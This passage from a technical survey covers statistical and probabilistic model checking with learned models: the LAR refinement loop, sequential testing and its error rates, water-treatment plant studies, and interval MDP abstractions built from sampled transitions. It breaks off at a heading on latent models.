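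Suppose the log contains 100 traces: 88 of the form 0000, two of the form 0001, two of the form 001 and eight of the form 0011. The learning algorithm, AALERGIA, arranges them in a tree of histories. All 100 begin with 00, of which 90 continue to 000 and 10 to 001. The algorithm merges two histories if they end in the same block and have similar futures. For histories $h_1$ and $h_2$, which occur at the start of $n_1$ and $n_2$ traces, every continuation $w$ must satisfy

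$$|P(w \mid h_1) - P(w \mid h_2)| < \sqrt{\frac{6\varepsilon \ln n_1}{n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\varepsilon \ln n_2}{n_2}}.$$

A larger ε leads to more merging, and the algorithm's convergence proof requires ε > 1. For the histories 00 and 000, the right-hand side is at least 0.53 + 0.55 = 1.08. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the algorithm merges these histories whatever their futures look like, because there are so few traces. With 10,000 traces for each history, the right-hand side could be as low as 0.15.

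The merged state has 100 + 90 = 190 visits, and 12 of them lead to the bad block. The chain moves to the bad block with probability 12/190, about 0.063, and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the bad block with probability 1, although only 12 of the 100 traces did. The error arises because the other 88 traces ended harmlessly, but the chain has no harmless end state and continues until it reaches the bad block.

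In the experiments, the probability was 1 for every system when the only predicate used was the one from the property. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the coarse abstraction and inappropriate merging.

AALERGIA also assumes that the traces are independent and that a trace's length doesn't depend on the states in it. A log that ends when a safety violation shuts the plant down would break the second assumption.

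### The sequential test

The first chain in the Crowds example moves from the harmless block to the bad one with probability 0.002 per step. A smallest counterexample for a threshold of 0.2 therefore has 112 paths, which differ only in how long they stay in the harmless block. PASS would use a solver to check which paths are real, but LAR has no program from which to build the solver's formulas. Instead, it records new traces and counts a hit whenever a trace follows a path in the counterexample.

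The sequential probability ratio test, due to Abraham Wald, decides after each trace whether to stop. It compares two possible hit rates, p + δ and p − δ, where δ is a margin set by the user. After n traces with d hits, the ratio of their likelihoods is

$$R = \left(\frac{p+\delta}{p-\delta}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{1-p-\delta}{1-p+\delta}\right)^{n-d}.$$

LAR accepts the counterexample as realizable when $R \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and rejects it as spurious when $R \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, where α and β are the permitted error rates. If $R$ falls between these boundaries, LAR records another trace.

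For p = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and α = β = 0.05, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Each hit multiplies R by 5/3 and each miss multiplies it by 15/17. Six hits in a row are enough to accept the counterexample, and 24 misses in a row to reject it. If the test is still running after 100 traces, it accepts with 25 or more hits and rejects with 15 or fewer.

The expected number of traces depends on the true hit rate. Wald's approximations give these values:

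| True hit rate | Expected traces | Chance of the verdict "realizable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 48 | 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 89 | 5% |
| 0.19 | 135 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 135 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 78 | 95% |
| 0.30 | 45 | 99.6% |

The error rates apply only outside the indifference region, which here runs from 0.15 to 0.25. A counterexample with a true probability of 0.19 is spurious, but the test accepts it about 40% of the time. Narrowing the region would reduce this problem but require more traces.

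Even outside the region, the error rates are approximate. Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in *Statistical Model Checking* that Wald's boundaries guarantee that the two actual error rates add up to no more than α + β, but one of them may exceed its own limit. In their example with limits of 0.2 and 0.1, the rates are guaranteed to be at most 0.222 and 0.125. In 10,000 simulated repetitions, the observed rates were 0.175 and 0.082.

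The calculation also assumes that the traces are new, but in the Crowds example Wang and colleagues include the original traces in the count. These traces determined the chain and therefore the counterexample. If they happen to contain too many bad runs, that excess both produces the counterexample and helps to confirm it.

### Which error rate limits false alarms

Wang and colleagues write that β limits the probability of accepting a spurious counterexample. With the boundaries they print, α does.

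*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the standard form of the test. The null hypothesis is that the rate is low, and we conclude that the rate is high if the test statistic reaches the upper boundary, (1 − β)/α. The parameter α limits the probability of a type-I error, which is concluding that the rate is high when it is low. In LAR, this error means reporting a spurious counterexample as real.

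Wang and colleagues choose the opposite null hypothesis, that the counterexample is real and the rate is high, which is allowed. *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018) also uses the high rate as its null hypothesis, but it concludes that the rate is low when the test reaches the upper boundary, so α keeps its usual role. In LAR, reaching the upper boundary supports the null hypothesis, but α and β are not exchanged.

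The mistake probably comes from Legay and Delahaye's overview, which LAR cites for the test. The overview divides the likelihood of the low rate by that of the high rate but accepts the high rate when the ratio is large, which is backwards. LAR inverts the ratio, which makes the verdicts correct, but keeps the overview's boundaries.

The experiments aren't affected because both rates are 0.05. But a user who wanted at most 1% false alarms might set β = 0.01 and α = 0.1. The upper boundary would then be only 9.9, and up to about 10% of spurious counterexamples could pass.

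### The most spurious transition and the classifier

If the test rejects the counterexample, LAR compares each transition's probability in the chain with its frequency in all the traces recorded so far. The "most spurious" transition is the one whose probability exceeds its frequency by the most. In the Crowds example, the chain stays in the harmless block with probability 0.998, while the observed frequency is 0.997. It moves to the bad block with probability 0.002, while the observed frequency is 0.003. LAR therefore selects the transition from the harmless block to itself, whose probability is 0.001 higher than its frequency.

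Next, LAR collects the snapshots in which the system was in the harmless block. It labels a snapshot positive if the next one was also in the harmless block and negative if not. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, looks for a linear inequality

$$\sum_i c_i x_i \ge c$$

that separates the two groups with the widest possible margin, where the $x_i$ are the logged variables and the $c_i$ and $c$ are learned numbers. To keep the predicate readable, LAR reduces the number of variables as far as it can.

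For Crowds, the result is "new < runCount". The variable "new" is 1 when a run of the protocol is about to start and 0 otherwise, and "runCount" is the number of runs left. According to Wang and colleagues, this condition separates the last run from the earlier ones. If the attackers haven't observed the sender before the last run, the count can no longer exceed 1. The next chain has a harmless final state, and the property holds.

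A solver proves that PASS's interpolants rule out an impossible path, but LAR's classifier only fits the recorded snapshots. In the experiments, the classifier had to label at least 80% of them correctly. If it falls short, LAR tries the next most spurious transition. If none works, LAR reports that verification was unsuccessful.

In a random system, the same state can stay in the block in one trace and leave it in another, so it can belong to both groups. Wang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the system is deterministic once all its variables are known. A stochastic network doesn't meet this assumption unless the log also includes the noise.

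The search for a spurious transition can also miss the cause of a false alarm. Wang and colleagues argue that a spurious counterexample must contain at least one transition with an inflated probability. But in the 100 traces above, 278 of the 290 steps that start in the harmless block stay there, and the other 12 lead to the bad block. A two-state chain with exactly these frequencies has no inflated transition, yet it reaches the bad block with probability 1. The cause is again how traces that have ended are treated. Refinement helps if the new predicate happens to separate finished runs from unfinished ones, as it does for Crowds.

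### Benchmarks and a simulated water plant

Wang and colleagues tested LAR on three PRISM benchmarks and on a simulator of a water-treatment plant. The simulator combines about 3,000 lines of control code with differential equations for the water. The property limits the probability that the raw-water tank runs too low. For each system, the initial traces had a total length of 20,000, and the threshold was 20% above the true probability. They calculated the true probability with PRISM for the benchmarks and estimated it from many simulated traces for the plant.

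The table shows some of the results. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept LAR's final predicates and learned a new chain from five times as many traces.

| System | True value | Threshold | Rounds | States | LAR's chain | Chain from more traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, smallest version | 0.146 | 0.175 | 2 | 6 | 0.155 | 0.156 |
| Crowds, largest version | 0.086 | 0.103 | 2 | 6 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
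| NAND circuit (20, 3) | 0.469 | 0.562 | 3 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.430 |
| NAND circuit (60, 1) | 0.270 | 0.323 | 2 | 6 | 0.146 | 0.229 |
| NAND circuit (60, 3) | 0.638 | 0.765 | 4 | 11 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| Water plant, setting 1 | 0.171 | 0.206 | 7 | 274 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Water plant, setting 2 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 12 | 930 | 0.141 | 0.189 |
| Water plant, setting 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 20 | 974 | 0.227 | 0.300 |

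LAR verified all 15 properties. AALERGIA and a genetic algorithm, which used the same traces without refinement, failed on about half of the systems, even though Wang and colleagues had selected suitable variables for them by hand on Crowds and the circuits. On the plant, neither could learn a model within the two-hour limit, because the variables are real numbers and every snapshot is different. LAR usually finished within minutes, and took about five seconds for a contract-signing protocol.

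Wang and colleagues also write that LAR's chains were at least as accurate as those of the other two algorithms in 14 of the 15 cases, but according to their published numbers, this is true in only 12. In the other three, one version of Crowds and two versions of the circuit, another algorithm came closer to the true value.

They then raised the thresholds to see whether easier properties would lead to coarser chains. For the benchmarks, thresholds 40%, 80% and 100% above the true value made little difference to the size of the chains. The plant's second setting showed the expected effect:

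| Threshold | Rounds | States | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the true value | 12 | 930 | 0.141 |
| 2 times | 11 | 693 | 0.229 |
| 3 times | 9 | 542 | 0.393 |
| 4 times | 7 | 532 | 0.423 |

The chains become smaller and less accurate as the threshold rises, but they remain good enough to prove the property. In the first setting, the chain shrank from 274 states to 204 when the threshold was three times the true value. In the third setting, it had 910 states for all the higher thresholds.

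Every property in these experiments is true, because every threshold lies above the true probability. A tool that always returned "verified" would have scored the same. The experiments therefore don't show how often LAR finds a real violation or how often it wrongly verifies an unsafe system.

### What a reported violation guarantees

Wang and colleagues' first theorem states that if LAR reports a counterexample, the probability that the system satisfies the property is "bounded" by β (their quotation marks). The letter β is wrong, but even with the correct letter, the statement would be false if "bounded" were taken literally. An error rate is the probability that the test accepts a counterexample given that it is spurious. The theorem describes the probability that the system is safe given that the test has accepted a counterexample, which also depends on how common spurious counterexamples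 are.

Suppose 95 out of 100 counterexamples are spurious and the test has an error rate of 0.05 in both directions. It will accept about five of the spurious ones and nearly all of the five real ones, so about half of the counterexamples it accepts will be spurious. In a refinement loop, most early counterexamples may well be spurious because the first abstractions are crude.

The loop also repeats the test. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error rates, but for twenty tests at 0.05 this sum is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the tests were independent and each had an actual error rate of 0.05, the probability would be 64%. It would be far lower, about 2%, if the true hit rate were 0.1 in every round of the example with threshold 0.2, because each test would then be wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But the user doesn't know the true hit rates,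 and Wang and colleagues don't correct for repeated tests.

A correction would require fairly few additional traces. Dividing an overall error rate of 0.05 among twenty tests gives each a rate of 0.0025 and raises the upper boundary from 19 to 399. At a true hit rate of 0.1, the expected number of traces rises from 48 to about 97. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, round i can use the rate 0.05/(i(i + 1)), because these rates never add up to more than 0.05.

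Wrongly rejecting a real violation can be a more serious error. Unlike PASS, LAR can then lose the violation, because its next chain may not be a sound abstraction, and the loop may end with "verified".

Even a correct verdict applies to an average over initial states. Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic system as a Markov chain by assigning probabilities to its initial states, for example equal ones. Suppose a tank starts at one of ten equally likely levels and always runs dry from the lowest level but never from the others. Its probability of failure is 0.1, which meets a threshold of 0.2. PASS would report this model as unsafe because the tank always fails from the lowest level.

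### What a "verified" verdict rests on

LAR runs no statistical test when the property holds on the learned chain, so an inaccurate chain can lead to a wrong verdict. In the NAND circuit (60, 1), the learned chain gave a probability of 0.1458, while the true value was 0.2695. The verdict was correct because both values were below the threshold of 0.323, but with a threshold of 0.2, the same chain would have led LAR to report a false property as verified. The runs with higher thresholds gave 0.128, 0.133 and 0.182, which were also too low. The event in this benchmark is harmless, since it means that the circuit works reliably, but if the event were dangerous, an underestimate of the same size would make LAR miss a real violation.

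A small number of runs may explain part of the error. If one run of the circuit takes 400 steps, traces totaling 20,000 steps contain only 50 runs, and the observed frequency of an event with probability 0.27 would typically be off by about 0.06.

In the plant's second setting, more traces would have changed the verdict. LAR's chain gave a probability of 0.141, below the threshold of 0.167. With the same predicates and five times as many traces, the result was 0.189, which would have failed the check and required more refinement. The loop stops at the first chain that satisfies the property, even if that chain happens to underestimate the probability.

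Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of traces can't guarantee a correct chain. They present the chain as a "proof obligation", meaning that the property holds if the chain is correct, and suggest checking the chain through expert review or further statistical tests. Their second theorem applies only with an unlimited number of traces, in which case the chain converges to the quotient of the system, which is known to be a sound abstraction.

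This argument is incomplete because the quotient keeps the different distributions within a block as separate choices, while a learned chain has only one distribution in each state, an average over the recorded runs. In the reduced five-state example, a chain learned from many traces would give 0.35 instead of the quotient's range of 0.2 to 0.5. This value is correct as long as half of the runs pass through s1. If the system later starts in s1 every time, the probability is 0.5, which is within the quotient's range, but the chain still gives 0.35.

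An appendix to the paper calculates how much data would make every transition probability in the chain accurate. For a chain with $m$ states, an error of at most ε and a permitted failure rate of δ, each state needs at least

$$n_0 = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2m^2}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

visits. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make the number negative.) With both limits at 0.05, the chain with 974 states would need about 3,500 visits to each state, or 3.4 million in total. Wang and colleagues call the bound conservative. It also takes the states as given, although LAR chooses them using the same data.

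### Logs from the real plant

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, applied a version of the method to the physical plant, a scaled-down testbed in Singapore. Public utility experts had tried for months to model it by hand and failed. Restarting the plant for every trace was impractical, so they used a four-day log for learning and a three-day log for testing. The properties they checked limit the share of time a sensor spends outside its normal range.

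The sequential test can't be used with fixed logs. Legay and Delahaye explain that its error rates determine how many runs to record, which requires being able to record more. The study instead compares the frequency of violations in the test log with the threshold. It calculates its confidence as if successive readings were independent, although most of the sensor values change very slowly.

Of 47 properties, 19 were never violated in the training log, and the study counted them as safe without learning a model. It verified 24 of the rest and reported four violations. But its results list two verified properties that the plant violated throughout the entire test log. One says that a conductivity sensor may read above 260 at most 72.5% of the time. The learned chain gave 64.7%, so the loop stopped without looking at the test log, where the share was 100%. (The results also list a third such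 property, but this one is probably a misprint, because the same sensor would have to read below 5 and above 100 at once.)

The study warns that its results may be unsound because the data are limited. It also suggests that the four violations it reported may have occurred because the plant had not settled into stable long-term behaviour within the seven days. The same explanation would also fit the two properties that it wrongly verified. Checking the test log after "verified" results too would have revealed both errors.

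### Testing the property directly

If new traces are available, a user can skip the chain and use statistical model checking, applying the sequential test to the property itself and counting every trace that reaches a bad state. For the threshold of 0.2, the test would need about 48 traces if the system's true probability of reaching a bad state were 0.1, as many as LAR needs to reject one counterexample with that hit rate. The test's error rates would then cover both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts.

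*Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) supports this option with an earlier comparison. It gave statistical model checking and two learning algorithms the same amount of time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and statistical model checking was significantly more accurate. The learned chains worked well for systems with few states, but the results for some larger ones were far from the true values. For a protocol whose failures are very rare, the learned chains gave a failure probability of 0 because no trace contained a failure, so they would satisfy any threshold. Statistical model checking also has difficulty with rare failures, but a test with stated error rates at least requires more traces when the threshold is low.

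The comparison predates LAR's automatic abstraction, and the LAR paper leaves a systematic comparison with statistical model checking to future work. Wang and colleagues write that it is hard to predict which would be faster, but they expect direct testing to do better when the system violates the property and to take a long time when the property has a low probability. LAR also produces a readable chain that can serve as a runtime monitor and can be used to check properties with no time limit, whereas recorded traces are finite.

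Both approaches are practical for a neural sampler because it can easily produce new traces, but both need a fixed policy. Legay and Delahaye warn that simulation can't handle a model that leaves some choices open, and LAR's extension to MDPs is future work. If LAR reports a violation on such traces, the violation is a statistical result about the sampler running with that policy, while "verified" applies only to the chain learned from the traces.

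## Transition probabilities estimated by sampling the learned model

A checker that can only query a learned model has to estimate every transition probability by counting sampled outcomes. LAR, the log-based loop from the previous section, treated the resulting frequencies as exact, so its "verified" verdicts could be wrong. A safer approach puts an interval around each frequency, wide enough to cover the sampling error, and solves the resulting interval MDP (IMDP).

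### From counts to intervals

Suppose the checker calls the model n times from one state with one action and counts how many next states fall in a target cell. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by h or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nh^2}$. Setting this expression equal to a permitted error rate γ gives the half-width of the interval:

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

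A verdict on the IMDP needs all the intervals to hold at once, so their error rates add up, as they do in LAR's repeated tests. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the usual solution of dividing the overall error rate equally among all combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 cells and 5 actions there are 50,000 combinations, so an overall rate of 0.05 gives each an error rate of one in a million. With 40,000 samples per cell and action, h is about 0.013.

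Dividing the error rate among the intervals has little effect on h, because γ appears inside a logarithm. Ten times as many intervals would raise h from 0.0135 to 0.0145. Halving h, however, takes four times as many samples.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a general inequality. For a frequency near 0.5, it reduces the half-width from 0.013 to about 0.012. The gain is much larger for rare events, which matter most for safety. If none of the 40,000 samples lands in the bad region, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.00036, while Hoeffding's is 0.013. If the same bound held at each of 100 steps, the upper bound on the total risk would be 0.036 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.74 with Hoeffding.

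### Sampling more or splitting the cell

A cell's interval has to cover the sampling error, h on each side, and the difference D between the highest and lowest transition probabilities in the cell. The interval is therefore at least about D + 2h wide. If the probability changes evenly across the cell, splitting the cell in two cuts D in half. But if the checker draws no new samples, each new cell keeps only 20,000 of the 40,000 samples, and h rises from 0.013 to 0.019.

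| Action taken | Total samples | Width if D = 0.10 | Width if D = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40,000 | 0.127 | 0.037 |
| split | 40,000 | 0.088 | 0.043 |
| sample more | 80,000 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| split and sample more | 80,000 | 0.077 | 0.032 |

Splitting without new samples narrows the interval if

$$\frac{D}{2} + 2\sqrt{2}\,h < D + 2h, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad D > 4(\sqrt{2}-1)\,h \approx 1.66\,h,$$

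which is about 0.022 here. If the checker can afford another 40,000 samples, it should also split the cell when D exceeds 1.17h, or about 0.016. Below that, it does better to keep the cell whole and use all the samples on it.

The number of samples needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions d. Halving every side of every cell produces $2^d$ times as many cells, and halving h as well takes four times as many samples in each cell. Halving the width of the intervals therefore takes about $2^{d+2}$ times as many samples, or 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten.

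The error rates also assume that the checker chose the cells without using the samples. If it uses the counts to decide how to split the cells, it should draw fresh samples for the new cells and reserve part of the error budget for later rounds.

### States that the checker never sampled

An interval computed from samples at one state applies only to that state. In the earlier example, the cell runs from 0 to 1, the next state from x is Gaussian with mean x and standard deviation 0.5, and the bad region starts at 1.5. A checker that samples only at x = 0 finds a risk of 0.0013 and misses the risk of 0.16 at x = 1. Spreading the samples evenly over the cell doesn't help, because the observed frequency then approaches the average risk, 0.041. An interval of 0.013 on either side of this average excludes the true risk at both ends of the cell.

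One way to cover the whole cell is to use a Lipschitz constant L for the model. With the same action and the same noise, two states at distance r then lead to next states at most Lr apart. The checker can therefore enlarge each sampled next state into a ball that contains the next states of the entire cell under that noise. A ball completely inside the target counts towards the lower bound, and a ball that touches the target counts towards the upper bound.

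In the example, L is 1, so sampling from the centre, x = 0.5, gives a ball of radius 0.5. The ball touches the bad region if the noise exceeds 0.5 (probability 0.16) and lies inside it if the noise exceeds 1.5 (probability 0.0013). Samples from the centre therefore give the correct bounds, apart from sampling error. Sampling from x = 1 gives a ball of radius 1, which touches the bad region with probability 0.84. The checker can choose where to sample a learned model, which is rarely possible with recorded data, so it should sample from the centre.

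Finding a valid L for a network is harder. A checker that controls the random seed can run the model from two states with the same noise and compare the results, but this can only prove that a proposed L is too small. A checker with access to the weights can multiply bounds for the individual steps of the computation, but the product may be far too large to be useful. For example, fifty steps that each stretch distances by up to 10% give a bound of about 117.

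Another way to cover the cell is to assume that the model adds noise with the same distribution in every state. Noise samples from one state are then valid for all states, and only the noise-free part of the model needs a bound over the cell. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, describe this construction for linear systems with known matrices and an unknown noise distribution.

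Alternatively, the checker can restrict its claim to a stated distribution of states. If runs start evenly spread over the cell, their risk in the first step is about 0.041. This figure can't be used as a transition probability for later steps, because runs that enter the cell from the right, for example, will cluster near its dangerous edge. The restriction works for complete runs that start from a stated distribution of initial states and follow a fixed policy.

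### An abstraction for unknown dynamics

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings et al., 2025) builds an IMDP from triples of state, input and next state, using Lipschitz constants and Clopper–Pearson intervals. The method assumes that the next state is a fixed but unknown function of the state, the control input and independent noise, and that valid Lipschitz constants for the state and the input are known. Earlier methods needed samples of the noise or noise-free observations of the dynamics, which are rarely available when the dynamics are unknown. This method can get all its data from a black-box simulator, so it also applies to a neural sampler.

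An action in this IMDP means "go to cell j" and doesn't correspond to a single input. The method makes the action available in a cell if at least 5% of the recorded transitions from that cell lead to j. It then divides the cell into smaller pieces, called voxels, and picks for each voxel the input with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching j. The cell's probability interval runs from the lowest of the voxels' lower bounds to the highest of their upper bounds. Using voxels makes the balls smaller without adding states to the IMDP.

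The test case was a car that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching an obstacle, with no time limit. The printed coordinates place the goal in the unsafe region, presumably by mistake. The data consisted of 200 million samples with 121 inputs, and the IMDP had 144 cells, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. Building it took 72 minutes, and solving it took less than a second. With nine voxels per cell, each voxel-input pair averaged about 1,275 samples.

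Without voxels, the guaranteed probabilities of success were vacuous, probably because of the car's dynamics. The next position is the current position plus a displacement, so L is 1 for the state, and every ball is at least as wide as the cell it came from. A ball that wide can hardly ever fit inside a target cell of the same size, so the lower bounds stay at or near zero. With four or nine voxels per cell, the balls were small enough to give useful bounds. The paper presents these bounds as maps and shows 100 simulated runs of the resulting controller.

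Nazeri and colleagues set the error rate of each interval to 0.05/10,000 and conclude that the whole IMDP is correct with probability at least 0.95, because it has fewer than 10,000 transitions. This count seems too low, because each transition combines the intervals of nine voxels. The method also chooses the input for each voxel by comparing intervals computed from the same data, so the chosen input is more likely than the others to have a bound that is too favourable. Covering every voxel, input and target would take about 22.7 million intervals. Correcting for that many would widen Hoeffding intervals by only about 26%.

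### One coordinate at a time

The factored abstractions that Nazeri and colleagues published in 2026 avoid this problem. They assign a fixed input to each action and divide the error budget among the bounds for every cell, action and target. The guarantee then covers all schedulers at once, including the one the solver selects based on the data.

Like the model-based abstraction of Mathiesen and colleagues, the method relies on independent noise to store separate intervals for each coordinate. With κ divisions in each of n dimensions and |A| actions, it needs $2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|$ bounds instead of $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$. For a robot with four dimensions, 30 divisions in each and nine actions, this is 1.7 billion bounds instead of 12 trillion. With fewer bounds, each gets a larger share of the error budget, so the method needs about 27% fewer samples for the same half-width. It also counts a ball's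 extent along each axis separately, so a ball that crosses a cell boundary in one coordinate still counts fully in the others.

The table compares guaranteed success probabilities with those of the 2025 method, called "flat" here. The numbers of samples are for each combination of cell and action.

| System | Samples | Flat | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 1,000 | 35.0% | 49.4% |
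| | 25,000 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Unicycle, 3 dimensions | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot, 4 dimensions | 1,000 | out of memory | 50.2% |
| | 25,000 | out of memory | 86.8% |

The advantage is greatest when samples are scarce. With 25,000 samples, however, the abstraction of the four-dimensional robot requires 182 billion transitions in total. Nazeri and colleagues built it on a personal computer in less than two and a half hours because the robot's dynamics are short formulas. A neural sampler that takes one microsecond per call would take about 50 hours to generate the samples alone, and a diffusion model that takes a millisecond would take almost six years on one processor.

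### Transitions that never appear in the data

Because sampling can't prove that a transition is impossible, all the upper bounds of Nazeri and colleagues are above zero. They point out that this makes the bounds on some properties trivial. Suppose a robot patrols forever, and no sample from its patrol area has entered the bad region. The one-step risk then has an interval such as [0, 0.00036], but the interval for the total risk is [0, 1], because even a tiny risk eventually leads to failure if it recurs forever.

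The car's IMDP has only about ten transitions per action, out of 145 possible targets, including the region outside the grid. It apparently omits targets that no ball touched. With 1,275 samples, the Clopper–Pearson interval would still allow each omitted target a probability of up to about 0.01.

Bahmani and colleagues study how such intervals affect requirements beyond reachability. They call an IMDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible, and unstable if nature can set the probability of some otherwise possible transitions to zero. Suppose a robot must visit its charger again and again, and each round of its patrol leads to the charger with a probability in [0.001, 0.1]. The robot will then charge infinitely often with probability 1. If the interval is [0, 0.1], nature can choose 0 every time, and the robot may never charge.

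A checker handles such requirements by running an automaton alongside the model to track the requirement. Small automata often have to guess, for example whether the robot has already left some region for the last time. One class of automata makes guesses that don't distort the probabilities in an ordinary MDP, and Bahmani and colleagues show that it also works for stable IMDPs. An unstable IMDP is more like a game against nature, so it needs automata that can guess correctly against an opponent. Deterministic automata also work, but they can be exponentially larger.

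For stable IMDPs, one of two algorithms fixes nature's choice, finds the best scheduler against it, and then updates nature's choice. It doesn't have to list all of nature's extreme choices, which can number 2,772 for a single action with 11 successors. Both algorithms were tested on drone and spacecraft models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

All these models were stable, but their appendix shows that a construction from Lipschitz balls may not be. The paper argues that IMDPs from model-based reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive probability. This argument doesn't cover unobserved transitions, which are only assumed to be impossible. Schnitzer and colleagues note that many existing methods assume that the possible successors are known in advance. Plain reachability doesn't need this assumption, because value iteration can handle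 intervals that include zero.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate a Lipschitz constant from data instead of assuming one. The constant bounds how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. To estimate the density from a state x, they centre a narrow Gaussian on each sampled next state and average the Gaussians, giving more weight to samples that started near x. They compute the transition probabilities from this density and the Lipschitz constant from how fast the density changes as x changes. The constant determines how fine the cells must be.

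In d dimensions, the errors of both estimates shrink at the rate $n^{-1/(3+d)}$ as the number of samples n grows, so halving them takes 32 times as many samples in two dimensions and 128 times as many in four. The noise may have very heavy tails, like those of a Cauchy distribution, but the density must be smooth, with bounded second derivatives and certain bounded third derivatives.

The rate gives a weaker guarantee than a known constant would. It describes what happens as n grows without limit and ignores terms that vanish faster, so on its own it can't confirm that a particular data set is large enough for a "safe" verdict.

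### Transitions that share unknown quantities

Ordinary intervals bound each transition probability separately, even when the same unknown quantity affects many of them. In an example by Schnitzer and colleagues, a controller communicates with a Mars rover over two unreliable channels. The probability of success at each position is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, with known weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and unknown reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

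Suppose the samples place $\theta_1$ in [0.8, 0.9] and $\theta_2$ in [0.6, 0.7]. At a third position, where both weights are 0.5, the rover has collected little data, so the interval is wider, at [0.5, 0.95]. The first two intervals imply that the probability there is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the third interval shrinks without new samples. The method combines these constraints into one region of possible parameter values.

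Finding the best scheduler is NP-hard in general if nature must use the same parameter values for every state and action. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let nature choose different values from the region for each state and action, or convert the region back into tighter intervals. Both options keep the guarantee, and Schnitzer and colleagues report substantially tighter estimates than with standard interval learning.

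If the third interval were [0.85, 0.95], no values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would fit all three. If the model structure is correct, the probability of an empty region is at most the overall error rate, so an empty region is evidence that the assumed structure is wrong. We can't detect such a contradiction by considering each interval separately. The method needs a finite model with known formulas, which a neural sampler doesn't provide, so it would be more useful for hand-written parts around the network, such as a model of a communication channel.

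### Testing a counterexample with simulated runs

If the IMDP's upper bound exceeds p, the solver returns a scheduler that may be dangerous. A checker can test this scheduler by picking an initial state and simulating complete runs of the learned model. At each step, it finds the cell containing the current state and takes the scheduler's action for that cell.

Suppose the threshold p is 0.2 and 248 of 1,000 runs reach the bad region. With a permitted error rate of 0.01, Hoeffding's one-sided bound subtracts $\sqrt{\ln(100)/2000}$, or about 0.048, from the observed frequency of 0.248. This leaves a lower bound just above 0.2, so the learned model violates the threshold. The conclusion doesn't depend on a Lipschitz constant or an accurate abstraction, because the runs come from the model itself. The runs can also be stopped after a fixed number of steps, since this can only lower the count.

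The same test can measure how much of a path set or critical subsystem is real. For a path set, the checker counts only the runs that follow one of the abstract paths, as LAR does. For a critical subsystem, it counts only the runs that reach the bad region without leaving the subsystem.

A failed test proves much less, because the scheduler may be dangerous only from initial states that the checker didn't test. Suppose runs may start anywhere between 0 and 10, and the scheduler is dangerous only from states between 7.31 and 7.33. There is a 98% chance that ten initial states picked at random will all miss this range. Even an upper confidence bound below p applies only to the initial state tested. To prove the counterexample spurious, the checker needs a bound for every possible initial state. If there are infinitely many, this again requires a Lipschitz constant or a similar assumption. Even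 then, other schedulers may be dangerous.

The checker can still refine the abstraction after a failed test. Refinement can't hide a violation here, as it can in LAR, because an IMDP with valid intervals remains a sound abstraction. If the checker tries many initial states and picks the one with the most failures, it should confirm the result with new runs, because this selection favours states whose first runs happened to fail unusually often.

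### How errors add up over a run

These tests and intervals concern the learned model. To transfer a result to the real system, we need a bound on the difference between the two. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Suppose this distance is at most η for every state and action. We can then imagine running the model and the system side by side with shared random draws, so that from the same state they take the same step with probability at least 1 − η. The probability that they separate at some point within T steps is at most

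$$1-(1-\eta)^T \le T\eta.$$

Until the model's run and the system's run separate, either both have reached the bad region or neither has. The probabilities that the model and the system reach it within T steps therefore differ by at most Tη. With η = 0.001 and T = 50, if the model's failure probability is at most 0.1, the system's is at most 0.15. With η = 0.02, the bound is useless at 50 steps because Tη equals 1.

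Putting the uncertainty into the transitions, as an IMDP does, works better for long runs, and Nazeri and colleagues give this as a reason for their approach. Suppose a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.9 in each round, fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise tries again, and each figure may be off by 0.01. The IMDP bounds the total probability of failure at 0.063 with no time limit, because runs tend to end early. By contrast, the bound Tη, with η = 0.01, reaches 1 after 100 steps.

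Total variation is also a very strict measure for continuous states. If a deterministic model predicts a position of 1.000 and the true position is 1.001, the distance is 1, the maximum, although the prediction is nearly perfect.

### Latent models with a measured error

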